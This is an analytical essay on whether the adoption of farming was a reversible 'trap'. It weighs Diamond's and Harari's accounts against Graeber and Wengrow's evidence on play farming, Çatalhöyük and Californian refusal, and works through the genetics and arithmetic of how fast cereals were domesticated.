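# Was the turn to farming reversible? Early cultivators, the trap narrative and arguments about AI lock-in

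## What is the farming trap, and what would count as getting out of it?

For most of the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, people lived by hunting, fishing and gathering wild plants. Farming began around the end of the last ice age, independently in several parts of the world, and now feeds nearly everyone alive. Scholars have long argued over why foragers took it up, and they also disagree about whether those who did could have stopped. According to one popular account, farming was a trap that people entered by small steps, that made their lives worse, and that they could not then leave. The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow dispute this in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), arguing that many societies moved in and out of cultivation for thousands of years.

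### Cultivation, domestication and committed farming

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "farming" for different things. Cultivation is work people do to help chosen plants grow, such as clearing, sowing, weeding and watering. *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication* (Fuller, Denham and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a group of behaviours and does not require the plants to differ from wild ones. Domestication is genetic change in a plant or animal that makes it depend on people to reproduce or thrive. Cereals show the difference best. A ripe ear of wild wheat shatters and drops its seed on the ground, whereas an ear of domesticated wheat holds together until someone threshes it, so the plant persists only where people keep sowing it.

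People can cultivate a plant for thousands of years before it is domesticated. In wheat, barley and rice, the non-shattering ear took some 2,000 to 4,000 years to become the norm, according to Larson, Piperno and colleagues (2014) in *Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies*. Archaeologists use the term "pre-domestication cultivation" for growing plants that are still genetically wild. Domestic traits can also evolve before people deliberately grow or keep a species. In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out that rye probably evolved its domestic traits as a weed in fields of other crops, and that dogs may have begun as scavengers at human rubbish heaps. They would extend the term "domestication" to any heritable change that results from contact with humans, including changes in city birds. A narrower sense, based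 on traits such as the non-shattering ear, is more useful for asking whether people could give up farming, because a crop that cannot seed itself is good evidence that somebody was sowing it.

Committed farming means an economy that gets most of its food from domesticated plants and animals. It can develop long after people start growing crops. Fuller and colleagues report that starch from human teeth shows people in the Ñanchoc Valley of north-western Peru were eating a range of crops by about 8,000 years ago. The irrigation ditches that mark landscape-scale farming there date from some 2,000 years later.

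Where commitment to farming begins is a matter of judgement, and Denham and Donohue, in *Mapping the Middle Ground between Foragers and Farmers*, find little agreement among archaeologists. Some look for domesticated species, some for the share of the diet those species supplied, and others for a whole way of life organised around growing food. Denham and Donohue also used George Murdock's *Ethnographic Atlas*, a compilation of data on recent societies. Societies whose main crop was a cereal depended on farming for 78% of their subsistence on average. The figure was 64% for those that relied on root and tree crops, and many more of these societies fell somewhere in the middle of the range. Denham and Donohue warn against applying these numbers directly to prehistory, since the societies in the atlas had millennia of history behind them. But the variation is a reason to ask how much of their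 food any supposed farmers grew.

The International Commission on Stratigraphy dates the start of the Holocene, the present warm period, to 11,700 years before AD 2000 (*Formal subdivision of the Holocene Series/Epoch*). Larson and colleagues place the beginnings of domestication for food at 12,000 to 11,000 years ago, and identify two periods of particular interest, one from about 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and another from 7,000 to 4,000. People had domesticated maize in southern Mexico by 8,700 years ago, and were planting bananas, taro and yams in New Guinea by about 7,000 to 6,400 years ago. Goring-Morris and Belfer-Cohen (2020) cite a much earlier experiment with cultivation at Ohalo II, a site in the Levant (the eastern Mediterranean coast and its hinterland), where people tried growing local plants some 10,000 years before the region's Neolithic farmers.

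Nobody has a settled count of the places where farming began. Larson and colleagues accept at least 11 independent regions, Fuller and colleagues perhaps more than 20, and a 2025 map from New York University's Institute for the Study of the Ancient World (ISAW) is titled *22 independent or nearly independent centers of plant domestication*. The word "nearly" matters because it is often unclear whether people in a region began farming on their own or got the idea from neighbours.

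### The trap narrative

The best-known short version of the trap narrative is Jared Diamond's 1987 *Discover* essay, *The Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race*. Diamond called the adoption of agriculture "a catastrophe from which we have never recovered", relying largely on skeletal evidence. In Greece and Turkey, the average height of men fell from 5 feet 9 inches among late ice-age foragers to 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people took up intensive maize farming around AD 1150, archaeologists excavated some 800 skeletons. Compared with the foragers before them, the farmers had nearly 50% more of the enamel defects that point to malnutrition and four times as much iron-deficiency anaemia. Life expectancy at birth dropped from about 26 years to 19.

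If farming was that bad, Diamond wrote, we must ask "how we got trapped by it". He answers that as populations slowly grew at the end of the ice age, bands had to produce more food or limit their growth. Some took the first steps toward farming without foreseeing the results, and had plenty of food until their numbers caught up with the supply. Farming women could bear a child every two years, while nomadic foragers spaced theirs four years apart. The farming bands outbred their foraging neighbours, then killed them or drove them off. In Diamond's account, then, other people were the main obstacle to returning to foraging, because foragers soon had nowhere left to live except land that farmers did not want. He says little about whether a single farming village could have quit.

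In *Sapiens*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari describes the small steps that led foragers into farming. Warmer, wetter weather after the ice age spread wild cereals across the Middle East. Foragers dropped some of the grain they carried back to camp, so more of it grew nearby. They camped for four weeks to harvest it, then five, then six, and eventually the camp became a village. People began to set seed aside, sow it deeper, hoe, weed and water. They expected each change to make them a little more secure. But settled women had more children, the children ate the surplus, and the next generation needed more fields. Harari estimates that the land around the oasis of Jericho once supported a band of about a hundred fairly healthy foragers, and by 8500 BC a cramped village of 1,000 people in worse health.

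Harari calls this the luxury trap because he thinks that, throughout history, luxuries turn into necessities and bring new obligations. He argues that people did not give up farming when the plan failed because the change had taken so many generations that nobody remembered living differently, and because population growth meant there was "no going back."

The most quoted lines on the subject in Harari's *Sapiens* tell the story from the crop's side: "We did not domesticate wheat. It domesticated us." Harari points out that wheat, once a wild grass of the Middle East, now covers about 2.25 million square kilometres, while the people who weeded and watered it developed back problems. Spengler and colleagues trace this reversal to the archaeologist David Rindos, who asked in 1984 which party had domesticated the other and concluded that either description would do. Taken literally, the line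 means only that natural selection favoured plants that people tended, which leaves open whether people could stop tending them.

### Three claims in one story

Diamond and Harari each treat three claims as one, though each claim needs different evidence: that farming made life worse, that nobody chose this outcome, and that people could not go back. "Trap" seems the right word only if all three are true. If life did not get worse, few people would have wanted to leave farming. If people chose the outcome, they knowingly accepted a hard bargain. If they could go back, farming was a mistake they could correct.

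The claim that life got worse rests on skeletons, such as those from Dickson Mounds, and on comparisons with recent foragers. Diamond reports that one group of Kalahari Bushmen spent only 12 to 19 hours a week getting food. Such comparisons are weaker evidence than the skeletons, as Diamond partly concedes when he notes that these groups have lived beside farmers for thousands of years. Spengler and colleagues argue that the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins exaggerated the data behind his famous picture of leisured foragers as the "original affluent society".

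Diamond and Harari both leave more room for choice than their slogans suggest. In Diamond's account, bands chose to produce more food but did not choose the consequences. Harari goes further and offers an alternative to his own account. At Göbekli Tepe, in south-east Turkey, foragers raised carved stone pillars weighing up to seven tons around 9500 BC, and einkorn, one of the domesticated wheats, originated about thirty kilometres away. He suggests that people may have taken up intensive cultivation to feed the builders of a temple, and accepted a harder life for its sake. Specialists have moved toward the view that crops evolved slowly and without anyone intending it. This gives the no-choice claim only limited support, because people who had no plan to breed a better wheat could still decide each spring whether to sow.

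This report tests the third claim, that there was no way back. It is logically separate from the others, because whether people can leave an arrangement doesn't depend on whether it suits them. Some academics defend the claim. According to Denham and Donohue's summary of his position, the archaeologist Peter Bellwood compares the adoption of agriculture to Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, an all-or-nothing commitment. *“Great Expectations,” or the Inevitable Collapse of the Early Neolithic* describes a "point of no return" as the common assumption about the first villages of the Near East, and then discusses how early village life in the Levant came to an end. By contrast with Bellwood, the archaeologist Bruce Smith regards economies between foraging and farming as stable ways of life in their own right.

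### Four patterns that are not the same

People who doubt the no-return claim tend to call the record "reversible" on the strength of quite different findings.

Slow adoption is the most common of these, and it proves the least. If a region took 3,000 years to move from gathering cereals to living on domesticated ones, that shows only the speed of the change. A ratchet, meaning a process that moves easily one way and is blocked in the other, can turn slowly. Harari himself describes a "gradual affair spread over centuries and millennia", and his argument requires a slow change because the forgetting takes generations. A long transition gives people time to turn back, but it doesn't show whether any did. Larson and colleagues think that the stages between wild and domestic did not necessarily follow one another in a "ratchet-like fashion", which is a claim about direction and needs separate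 evidence.

In long mixing, people grow some food for centuries while living mainly on wild resources. This is evidence against the idea that sowing a first field is enough to lead people into dependence on farming. It would be a serious problem for Harari's sequence, in which each small improvement leads to the next. It would not show that a village that already depended on its fields could give them up, because people who lived mainly on wild resources had not become dependent on farming.

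Foragers who know about farming may also refuse it, like the Bushman in Diamond's essay who asked why his people should plant when the world had so many mongongo nuts. Such refusals show that taking up farming was optional, but they don't show whether farmers could stop, because the people who refused had never farmed. Diamond and Harari both allow for refusers and expect farmers to overwhelm most of them.

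Only abandonment, in which people who had farmed stop farming, bears directly on the no-return claim. How much a case shows depends on what the group gave up. Dropping a crop that supplied a tenth of the group's food is much easier than dropping its staple, and giving up cereals while keeping cattle is a partial exit.

### Who left, and how much changed?

Abandonment is also ambiguous because it can mean either reversion or replacement. In reversion, the same population, or its descendants, gives up cultivation in whole or in part. In an invented example, a lakeside village of 200 people lives on millet. After a run of bad harvests some families turn to fishing, fewer sow each year, and the grandchildren of the millet growers live on fish and wild plants. It would be replacement if instead a fever killed most of the villagers, the survivors moved away, and eighty years later hunters from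 the hills, whose ancestors never sowed anything, camped among the ruined houses.

Food remains alone may not show whether farmers gave up millet (reversion) or were replaced by people who didn't grow it (replacement), since in both cases the millet disappears. Telling them apart takes evidence of descent, such as ancient DNA, or of continuity in houses, pots and burials. Reversion shows that farmers found a way out of the trap, but replacement is compatible with it, since the villagers may have died or fled because they had no other way to live.

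Living foragers pose the same puzzle, because small bands living off a forest can have different histories. Oota, Pakendorf and colleagues (2005), in *Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group*, argued that the Mlabri, foragers in northern Thailand, descend from a few people who left a farming society. Waters (2005), in *Comment on “Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group”*, answered that the Mlabri may just as well be an extreme case among highland groups, most of which have long mixed planting and foraging. For the Punan Batu of Borneo, by contrast, the genetic analysis in *Deep ancestry of collapsing networks of nomadic hunter–gatherers in Borneo* supports descent from foragers who lived there before farmers arrived.

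Reversibility depends on scale as much as on descent. A change can be irreversible for one community, for a region or for the whole world, and an answer for one does not necessarily hold for the others. Harari's point about people who no longer remember another life concerns the community. His remark that "It only took one" band to make agriculture irresistible concerns the region, since a village might go back to foraging and still lose its hunting grounds to neighboring farmers. Conversely, a whole region can stop farming without any community in it reverting, if people who don't farm replace the farmers.

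Because farming began separately in many places, a full worldwide return to life without it was very unlikely, even if local returns were common. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 11 centres had an even chance of giving up farming for good, independently of the others. The chance that all 11 would do so is 1 in 2,048. Real regions were not independent. A drought across a continent could hit several at once, while seed from a neighbour could restart farming where it had lapsed. Still, a proven reversion in one valley would refute the no-return claim for communities but barely weaken it for the world as a whole.

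## What do Graeber and Wengrow claim about the first farmers?

The best-known case against the claim that farming was irreversible began in *How to change the course of human history*, an essay on inequality for the online magazine *Eurozine*. Graeber and Wengrow (2018) wrote there that agriculture "did not mark an irreversible threshold in social evolution". They reported that the move from mainly wild food to farmed food typically took about three thousand years. During that time, people in places as far apart as Amazonia and the Fertile Crescent (the arc of land from the eastern Mediterranean to western Iran where people first grew wheat and barley) were "play farming", switching back and forth between foraging and growing crops.

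Three years later, Graeber and Wengrow (2021) gave the subject two chapters in *The Dawn of Everything*. Their essay had said that early farmers switched "annually" between ways of getting food, but a nearly identical sentence in the book leaves out "annually". The weaker wording is easier to defend. Some Amazonian peoples were still switching between ways of getting food with the seasons in the twentieth century, but seeds and bones from a Neolithic village would rarely show what its people did from one year to the next.

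The two chapters range widely and don't list their premises. Put in order, the argument runs like this:

1. Domestication could have taken decades, but it took about 3,000 years. This is a finding, though specialists dispute the starting date.
2. During that time people moved in and out of cultivation. It is a finding that the trend toward farming sometimes went backwards. The picture of communities coming and going freely is an interpretation.
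3. Early cultivators preferred light methods that did not bind them. Excavation can show where they planted, but their wish to stay unbound is an interpretation.
4. Elsewhere, people refused farming or dropped it. This is a finding, but most of what the book says about their reasons is interpretation.
5. So planting a seed was no point of no return. This is an inference from everything above it.
6. The real question is therefore how people later "got stuck". This is a judgement about what historians ought to be explaining.

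### Three thousand years of what?

Graeber and Wengrow cite experiments from the 1980s to argue that domestication could have taken 20 to 30 years with simple harvesting methods, or 200 at most. They rely on grain sizes and the seeds of field weeds from archaeological sites to work out how long it actually took. In their reading, people in northern Syria were cultivating wild cereals by 10,000 BC at the latest, and the crops were not fully domesticated until about 7000 BC. They use the difference between the possible and actual durations to argue against Harari's line that wheat domesticated us. If wheat had determined how fast domestication went, they argue, people and wheat would have become dependent on each other within a few generations.

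In *Stop making sense*, the historian Ian Morris (2022) disagrees with much of the book but finds few factual errors in it. One is the date of 10,000 BC. He traces it to rye seeds from Abu Hureyra in Syria and thinks later studies have disproved it. The correction makes little difference to the book's argument, because Morris himself describes a transition of 3,000 years. He writes that domesticated plants rose from under 20% to over 80% of the plant remains at Near Eastern sites between about 9500 and 6500 BC.

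A bigger difficulty is that Graeber and Wengrow give 3,000 years both as the time cereals took to become domesticated and as the time people took to go from living mostly on wild food to living mostly on farmed food. These two changes need not have happened at the same pace. A village could depend heavily on a crop that was still genetically wild, or grow a fully domesticated one as a minor food.

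There is less evidence that people moved in and out of cultivation. Morris says most experts now accept that the drift toward domesticated plants regularly reversed. But grain sizes and weed seeds from many sites can show slow, uneven change across a region without showing that any one village stopped sowing and later started again. In the book's most direct example, Graeber and Wengrow write that fisher-foragers around the lake in Egypt's Fayum oasis took up and abandoned farming practices "largely as it suited them".

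### Farming on receding floods

Graeber and Wengrow argue that serious farming was hard work, which is why people who knew how to grow cereals didn't grow more of them. Weeding, maintaining the soil, threshing and winnowing all took time from hunting, crafts, travel and festivals. They think many early cultivators avoided much of this labour through flood-retreat farming on the edges of rivers and lakes that flooded every year.

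The flood sifts and renews the soil, so people don't need to plough it. As the water drains away, it leaves damp, fertile mud, and people scatter their seed on it. They don't have to clear forest, weed or irrigate, though they may build low banks of earth or stone to steer the water. After the harvest they wait for the next flood. Graeber and Wengrow think people at Çatalhöyük, a Neolithic town in what is now central Turkey, most likely sowed in late spring as the Çarşamba River fell. The crop could ripen in as little as three months.

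In flood-retreat farming, a plot that was fertile last year may be under water or dried out this year, so nobody gains much by marking its boundaries or claiming it permanently. Graeber and Wengrow infer that this kind of farming favoured holding land in common, or at least redistributing plots from time to time, but they do not say that it made people equal. As a recent parallel, they quote a geographer's 1929 description of Pueblo farming in New Mexico. The best places to plant there kept shifting as streams cut and filled their beds, so farmers had to leave fields periodically and return to them later.

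Several of the earliest farming sites were near water, with Jericho and Tell Aswad beside springs or lakes and Abu Hureyra and Jerf el-Ahmar on the banks of the Euphrates. Wild cereals grew most thickly in the rainier hills, so people who carried seed down to these lowland plots were separating their crop from its wild relatives, which should have sped up domestication. Graeber and Wengrow therefore find the long delay in domestication even more striking, and conclude that people did the minimum of farming needed to stay in places they had chosen for hunting, fishing and trade.

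The method of farming is not enough to support this conclusion. Sowing on mud would suit people who wanted to limit their involvement in farming, but it would equally suit people who wanted as much grain as possible for the least effort. Those people might have become dependent on the grain without noticing.

Early microscopic studies of cereals from Çatalhöyük pointed to dry fields, which would have been at least eight miles from the town. Later work favoured the nearby floodplain, a view Graeber and Wengrow accept. Their general model goes back to a 1980 article by the archaeologist Andrew Sherratt. *Resilience and Adaptation of Agricultural Practice in Neolithic Çatalhöyük, Turkey* (Ayala, Bogaard and Charles, 2022), published after Graeber and Wengrow's book, departs from the earlier models. It reports that the townspeople planted a variety of crops in a range of wetter and drier conditions,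 within and beyond a broad belt of small river channels. Ayala and colleagues call this planting strategic, which sounds like more planning than the "distinctly lackadaisical way to raise crops" that Graeber and Wengrow describe. The argument about shifting plots may also not apply to fields beyond the reach of the floods.

### Play farming and the ecology of freedom

Graeber and Wengrow take the idea of play from a Greek festival. In high summer the women of ancient Athens sowed fast-sprouting grain and herbs in pots and baskets, carried them up to the rooftops and left them to wilt, in mourning for the mythical hunter Adonis. Plato contrasted these gardens with the work of a serious farmer. Graeber and Wengrow suggest that the first cultivation may have been closer to the festival than to serious farming, or a side effect of people wanting to stay longer in a good place for hunting and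 trading. They prefer to call it gardening rather than agriculture, and they credit much of the skill to women, who do most of the gathering and processing of wild plants in nearly every society anthropologists have recorded.

Graeber and Wengrow's broader name for this way of life is "the ecology of freedom", after the title of a 1982 book by the social theorist Murray Bookchin. They consider Bookchin's account of prehistory decades out of date, but keep his view that the way people treat the natural world depends on how they treat one another. They use the phrase to mean the opposite of being a peasant, someone the anthropologist Eric Wolf called "existentially involved in cultivation". People who live in an ecology of freedom can take up farming and leave it, can raise crops and animals without organising their lives around them, and eat such a range of foods that a failed crop is not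 "a matter of life and death". Graeber and Wengrow also call this "play farming" for short.

Their clearest example is the Nambikwara of Brazil. Well into the twentieth century, the Nambikwara spent each rainy season in riverside villages, growing manioc, maize, beans and other crops in mixed gardens. In the dry season they abandoned the gardens, split into small bands and lived by hunting and gathering. The next year they planted again, often somewhere else.

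Not all of the cases that Graeber and Wengrow call play farming resemble the Nambikwara. They write of people moving freely in and out of farming "or hovering on its threshold", and they treat play farming as another name for Bruce Smith's low-level food production, a lasting economy in which people grow some food but live mainly on wild resources. But a society can remain at that stage for 3,000 years without ever giving up its crops, in which case it is not an example of people leaving farming.

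Graeber and Wengrow do not think all early farmers lived this way. They contrast play farmers with "serious" ones, mainly the first farmers of central Europe, the cattle-keepers of the Nile valley and the Lapita voyagers who settled islands across the Pacific. All three groups relied on domesticated species and arranged their lives around them. The central Europeans, who did worst, grew fewer kinds of crop than their predecessors in the Middle East, and their population crashed between 5000 and 4500 BC. Graeber and Wengrow present this as proof that early farming could fail. The crash is also what one would expect under the trap narrative if people had narrowed their diet too far to fall back on other foods.

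### Çatalhöyük, a farming town that celebrated hunting

People founded Çatalhöyük around 7400 BC and lived there for some 1,500 years. At its height it covered thirteen hectares and held about 5,000 people, in mud-brick houses packed so tightly that there were no streets and residents entered through the roof. Domesticated cereals, pulses, sheep and goats supplied most of their food. The archaeologists who first dug there in the 1960s saw the town as a monument to the new farming life. They took its clay figures of women for a fertility goddess and the ox skulls on its walls for those of domestic cattle.

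Excavations since the 1990s have overturned much of this. The skulls came from aurochs, the large and dangerous wild ancestors of cattle. The wall paintings show men and boys hunting and baiting boar, deer, bears and bulls. Graeber and Wengrow point out that the town's art and ritual hardly refer to farming at all, and that this stayed true for a thousand years. (Archaeologists have dug only about 5% of the site, although surveys give no particular reason to expect the rest to differ.)

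The people of Çatalhöyük could probably have had domestic cattle. Herders near the upper Tigris and Euphrates had domesticated them a thousand years before the town was founded, and its founders got their crops, sheep and goats from that general direction. Yet cattle in the area stayed wild until about 6000 BC. Graeber and Wengrow see no environmental obstacle, so they assume that people refused domestic cattle. In their explanation, hunting aurochs brought prestige, perhaps especially to men, and keeping docile cattle would have undermined it.

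This guess seems reasonable, and it counts against the idea that people had to accept farming as a single package. It is weaker evidence about whether they could give farming up. By the definition used here, Çatalhöyük was a committed farming economy, and it arose near the end of the 3,000 years, when domestication was almost complete. Its people could admire hunters and turn down cattle, but Graeber and Wengrow give no reason to think that 5,000 of them could have gone back to living on wild food.

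### The Californian refusal

Graeber and Wengrow call the indigenous peoples of California "anti-agricultural" rather than pre-agricultural. Maize had reached the neighbouring Southwest from Mexico and Central America around 4,000 years ago, and Californians traded widely enough to have heard of it. They also had the skills to grow crops, since many peoples of California and the coast to the north planted tobacco and other plants, such as springbank clover and Pacific silverweed, for rituals and feasts. But none of them took up crops as everyday food. Diamond, in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, lists California among the places that farming failed to reach. Graeber and Wengrow argue that farming did reach California and that the people there rejected it.

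The usual explanation for why Californians did not farm is that acorns and pine nuts gave a better return than maize. Graeber and Wengrow agree that this was "no doubt" true on the whole, but they find it hard to believe that maize was not worth growing anywhere along several thousand miles of varied coast, or that nobody would have found a use for beans or squash. They explain the refusal by schismogenesis, in which neighbouring peoples define themselves against one another. Most Californians rejected the slave-keeping of the Northwest Coast, for instance, and Graeber and Wengrow think they rejected farming just as firmly.

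There is good evidence that Californians knew how to plant and chose not to grow staples, but their motives are much less certain. Graeber and Wengrow's argument relies heavily on how uniform the refusal was. Peoples who shared the same good staple, and stored and cooked it in the same ways, might also have turned down the same crops without objecting to them on principle. Graeber and Wengrow acknowledge that how far to explain history by free choice and how far by circumstance is "largely a matter of taste", and say they chose to favour choice because their book is about freedom.

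Since Californians had never lived by farming, the Southwest is a better test of the trap narrative. Graeber and Wengrow write that people there gradually abandoned maize and beans over the 500 years or so before Europeans arrived, some of them after growing these crops for thousands of years. They also describe foragers from eastern California who spread as far as Utah and Wyoming and replaced peoples who had farmed. They count both as farming in retreat, but only the first could be a case of farmers returning to foraging.

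### In what sense did people get stuck?

By "stuck", Graeber and Wengrow mostly mean stuck in hierarchy, though readers of Harari may expect them to mean stuck with farming. In their 2018 essay, they ask how people who had moved "back and forth between different political systems" for so long came to be stuck, and the book is also chiefly about hierarchy. In its opening pages, also excerpted as *Do Things Have to Be This Way?* (2021), they deny that agriculture was "an irreversible step toward inequality".

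Whether people could stop farming is a separate question from whether farmers could live as equals. Çatalhöyük depended on its crops and flocks, yet archaeologists have found no sign of a central authority there. Graeber and Wengrow also point to villages from Russia to the Scottish Highlands that periodically redistributed their farmland, often by drawing lots for strips of good and poor soil. These villages are evidence that farming did not force people into private ownership, although the villagers still had to farm to eat.

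Graeber and Wengrow concede that over the long term our species "has become enslaved to its crops". They also imagine a sceptic who says that the first faltering steps matter less than the outcome, since farming societies had taken over nearly all of Eurasia by 500 BC. They answer that nobody can jump from the beginning of the story to the end and assume they know what happened in between. This is fair advice to historians, but they don't dispute the sceptic's facts. The book also doesn't explain how the flexibility ended. *‘The Dawn of Everything’ rewrites 40,000 years of human history*, a generally warm review in Science News, calls this the big question that Graeber and Wengrow can't yet answer.

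### Was it play, and who disagrees?

In *Resetting History's Dial?*, the historian Walter Scheidel (2022) accepts most of what the book reports about early farming, including the long transitions and the reversals. "All of this is true and important," he writes, but he also thinks farming could still be a trap if people fell into it slowly. He dislikes the term "play farming" because putting food on the table day after day "must have been serious business no matter how it was obtained".

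This objection to the word "play" is hard to answer, but it partly misses the idea, which is defined by how much people depend on their crops. Someone who can fall back on fish and nuts may work hard at a garden and still survive its failure. Wengrow used "play" in a similar sense in a 2022 interview, published as Sideris and Wengrow's *A prolegomenon to some future history*, where he paired it with experimentation and called the story of Eden a parable about the dangers of both. But the book sometimes uses the idea of play to mean more than a lack of dependence. One chapter describes the beginnings of farming in the Middle East as "fairly leisurely, even playful" and says that no crisis forced it on anyone. The next chapter says that people often took up farming only as a last resort and that it tended to begin where wild food was scarcest, which would mean that many of the first farmers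 were not playing.

Scheidel also accuses Graeber and Wengrow of attacking straw men. They write that most scholars take for granted that farming was from the start about producing more food for growing populations. Scheidel calls this "simply untrue" of current scholarship. Morris makes a milder version of the point. He thinks older accounts look dated because they predate the new evidence, and that it would not take much work to bring the relevant parts of *Guns, Germs, and Steel* into line with it.

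Graeber and Wengrow anticipate some of this criticism. They say that almost no one, if pressed, would defend the related idea that farming has to bring inequality, because it is "an obvious straw man", yet most general histories assume it. That seems a good defence of criticising popular books, which reach far more readers than specialist journals do. It doesn't justify the sentence about "most scholars", where Scheidel appears to be right. Harari is a fairer target, since he does write as if wheat led people along. But a slow start to farming contradicts his gradual account only if people chose to go slowly.

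## Why did domestication take thousands of years, and does the delay show choice?

Early cultivators may have gone slowly on purpose, or their crops may have changed slowly for reasons nobody noticed. To decide between the two, we need to know how harvesting changes a cereal and how fast it can.

### How reaping changes a crop

An ear of wild wheat or barley is a stack of spikelets, the small husked units that hold the grain. As the ear ripens, the joints between the spikelets break from the top down and the ear shatters. Each spikelet is shaped like an arrow, with barbs and long bristles that help it get into the soil before birds, rodents and ants find it. In domesticated plants the joints hold, and the spikelets have lost most of the features that helped them bury themselves. In *Proporcions de domesticacio mesurables en blats i ordis silvestres en conreus primitius*, the Catalan version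 of a 1990 study, Hillman and Davies point out that domesticated cereals have not gone wild anywhere in the Near East, although grain constantly spills along farm tracks and around threshing floors.

A wild spikelet drops off cleanly at the joint and has a smooth scar at its base, whereas threshing tears a domesticated one and leaves a rough scar. Archaeologists usually measure how far domestication had gone at a site by the share of rough scars among the charred remains.

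Plants with tough ears arise by mutation in wild stands, but they leave almost no offspring there. Hillman and Davies estimated that there was one for every two to four million ordinary plants. In a field, whether they become more common depends on how people harvest. Most recorded gatherers of wild grass seed preferred to knock the ripe ears over a basket, which collects the loose spikelets and leaves the tough ears standing. The harvested seed therefore has an even smaller share of the tough-eared type than the field did. Reaping a half-ripe crop with a sickle, or pulling the plants up by the roots, has the opposite effect, because the jolt shakes spikelets off the wild ears while the tough ears stay whole. If people then sow what they brought home, tough ears make up a slightly larger share of the next crop. Cutting a completely green crop doesn't change the share, since no ear has begun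 to break.

### Twenty years on paper

In 1974 Hillman and Davies harvested one-square-metre plots in dense stands of wild einkorn in two mountain areas of Turkey, using different methods, and counted the spikelets they collected and the ones that fell. They recovered a little over 40% of the wild spikelets when they used a sickle or uprooted the plants. They recovered nearly all the spikelets from tough-eared emmer, a related wheat they used for comparison. The selection coefficient *s* against the wild type was about 0.6, meaning that a wild plant contributed 60% less seed to the next sowing than a tough-eared one.

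Hillman and Davies fed this figure into a computer model of a self-pollinating crop in which a single gene controls the ear and the tough version starts at a frequency of one in a million. Tough ears took over in about 20 years with *s* at 0.6, and in nearly 200 with *s* at 0.1. They suspected that the slower figures were more realistic, since people had good reason to cut the crop early and lose less of it. Waiting for the mutation would have added little time, because a family that got a quarter of its calories from wheat would have sown between 0.4 and 2.8 hectares, and a tough-eared plant would probably have appeared on that much land within about five years.

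Hillman and Davies admit that their measurements were rough. They used a metal sickle and too few plots, and their attempts to repeat the work at Cardiff failed. One summer was so wet that even the wild ears stayed whole, and the next year they sowed too late for the wild plants to form ears. But a later accident supports their main result. At Jalès in southern France, where researchers grew wild einkorn for 19 years, a few tough-eared plants got into one of the plots and became dominant in less than ten years.

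The range of 20 to 200 years that Graeber and Wengrow quote applies only to crops that people reaped in one of two ways, at the right stage of ripeness, and in some cases on fresh land every year. On old fields, the wild spikelets that fell during one harvest came up in the next crop and could greatly outnumber the few tough-eared plants. Hillman and Davies used the term "non-domestication cultivation" for sowing and harvesting that would keep a crop wild indefinitely. They thought many early farmers may have worked this way until they got domesticated seed from somebody else. So a delay of thousands of years does not by itself conflict with the experiment.

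### What the excavated ears show

In *Geographic mosaics and changing rates of cereal domestication*, Allaby, Stevens and colleagues (2017) compiled counts of spikelet scars from sites across the Fertile Crescent and the lower Yangtze. The Near Eastern record is best for barley, which was almost purely wild before 9500 BC. Between 9000 and 8500 BC tough ears reached as much as 30% at a few sites, and after 7400 BC some sites had only tough ears. This fits the slow rise in domesticated plants across the Near East that Morris describes.

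The wheats have a thinner record. Allaby and colleagues had 672 identifiable remains of emmer and 504 of einkorn, spread across about 3.5 million square kilometres and several thousand years. At Tell Qaramel in Syria, their earliest einkorn site, about 22% of the ears were already tough before 10,000 BC, though that date could be a thousand years too early. Yet the einkorn at two later sites, Jerf el Ahmar and Dja'de, seems to have been entirely wild.

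Nobody has found a site occupied throughout the whole process, so the slow curve combines data from different villages, which did not all start at the same time. Kabukcu, Asouti and colleagues (2021) found in *Pathways to plant domestication in Southeast Anatolia* that people at Gusir Höyük in south-east Turkey first relied on nuts and the wild ancestors of legume crops, and began to manage cereals only from around 8500 BC. If each village had domesticated its crops within 200 years, but at a different date from its neighbours, the regional average would still have risen slowly. But most sites should then have either wild ears or tough ones, and many have a mixture.

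Some specialists think the mixtures are misleading. Peleg, Abbo and Gopher (2022), in *When half is more than the whole*, favour a quick domestication by people who knew what they were selecting. They point out that emmer has two copies of the gene that makes the ear brittle. If only one copy works, the upper half of the ear shatters and the lower half holds together, so a single plant can leave both kinds of scar. They found ears like this in wild stands in Israel and confirmed the two kinds of scar under an electron microscope. Early and late harvests from the same stand would give different proportions, so a change in harvest dates could be mistaken for evolution.

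This is a good reason to distrust small differences between emmer sites. It applies less to barley, in which a mutation in either of two genes toughens the whole ear, and the barley record is the largest and shows equally slow change. Half-shattering ears also could not produce the late sites where every ear was tough. Even so, low percentages of rough scars mean little, because about 10% of the scars in modern wild barley are rough, as Whitlam, Flohr and colleagues (2026) note in *Developmental plasticity under human management shaped cereal evolution prior to domestication*.

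### The arithmetic of a slow change

The speed of the change gives an estimate of how strong selection was. In a crop that pollinates itself, the ratio of tough-eared to wild plants grows by a factor of roughly 1 + *s* every year. For small values of *s*, the number of generations a trait needs to go from a share *p*₀ of the crop to a share *p*₁ is therefore about

(1/*s*) × ln[*p*₁(1 − *p*₀) / (*p*₀(1 − *p*₁))]

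If a trait starts in one plant in 10,000 and spreads to 99% of them, the expression in square brackets is about 990,000, and its natural logarithm is 13.8. With *s* at 0.1, the change takes 138 generations, or 138 years for an annual crop. With *s* at 0.005, it takes about 2,760 years. If the trait starts in one plant in a million and *s* is 0.1, the formula gives 184 years, close to the 180 in Hillman and Davies's table.

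Three thousand years of change therefore implies very weak selection. At an *s* of 0.005, tough-eared plants had an advantage of one seed in 200, too little for a farmer to notice. Allaby and colleagues worked out *s* for particular crops and periods by linking sites that were close in place, date and share of tough ears. The last column of the table applies the formula to their figures and to the experimental ones.

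| Estimate | *s* | Years from 0.01% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Hillman and Davies, field trials | 0.6 | 15 |
| Hillman and Davies, crop cut less ripe | 0.1 | 138 |
| Allaby and colleagues, barley in the northern Levant | over 0.005 | under 2,760 |
| Allaby and colleagues, rice at its peak, about 4750 BC | 0.0033 | 4,180 |
| Allaby and colleagues, einkorn after 8000 BC | 0.003 | 4,600 |
| Allaby and colleagues, emmer around 8000 BC | 0.001 | 13,800 |

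(For a value as large as 0.6 the shortcut is inaccurate, and −ln(1 − *s*) has to replace *s*.)

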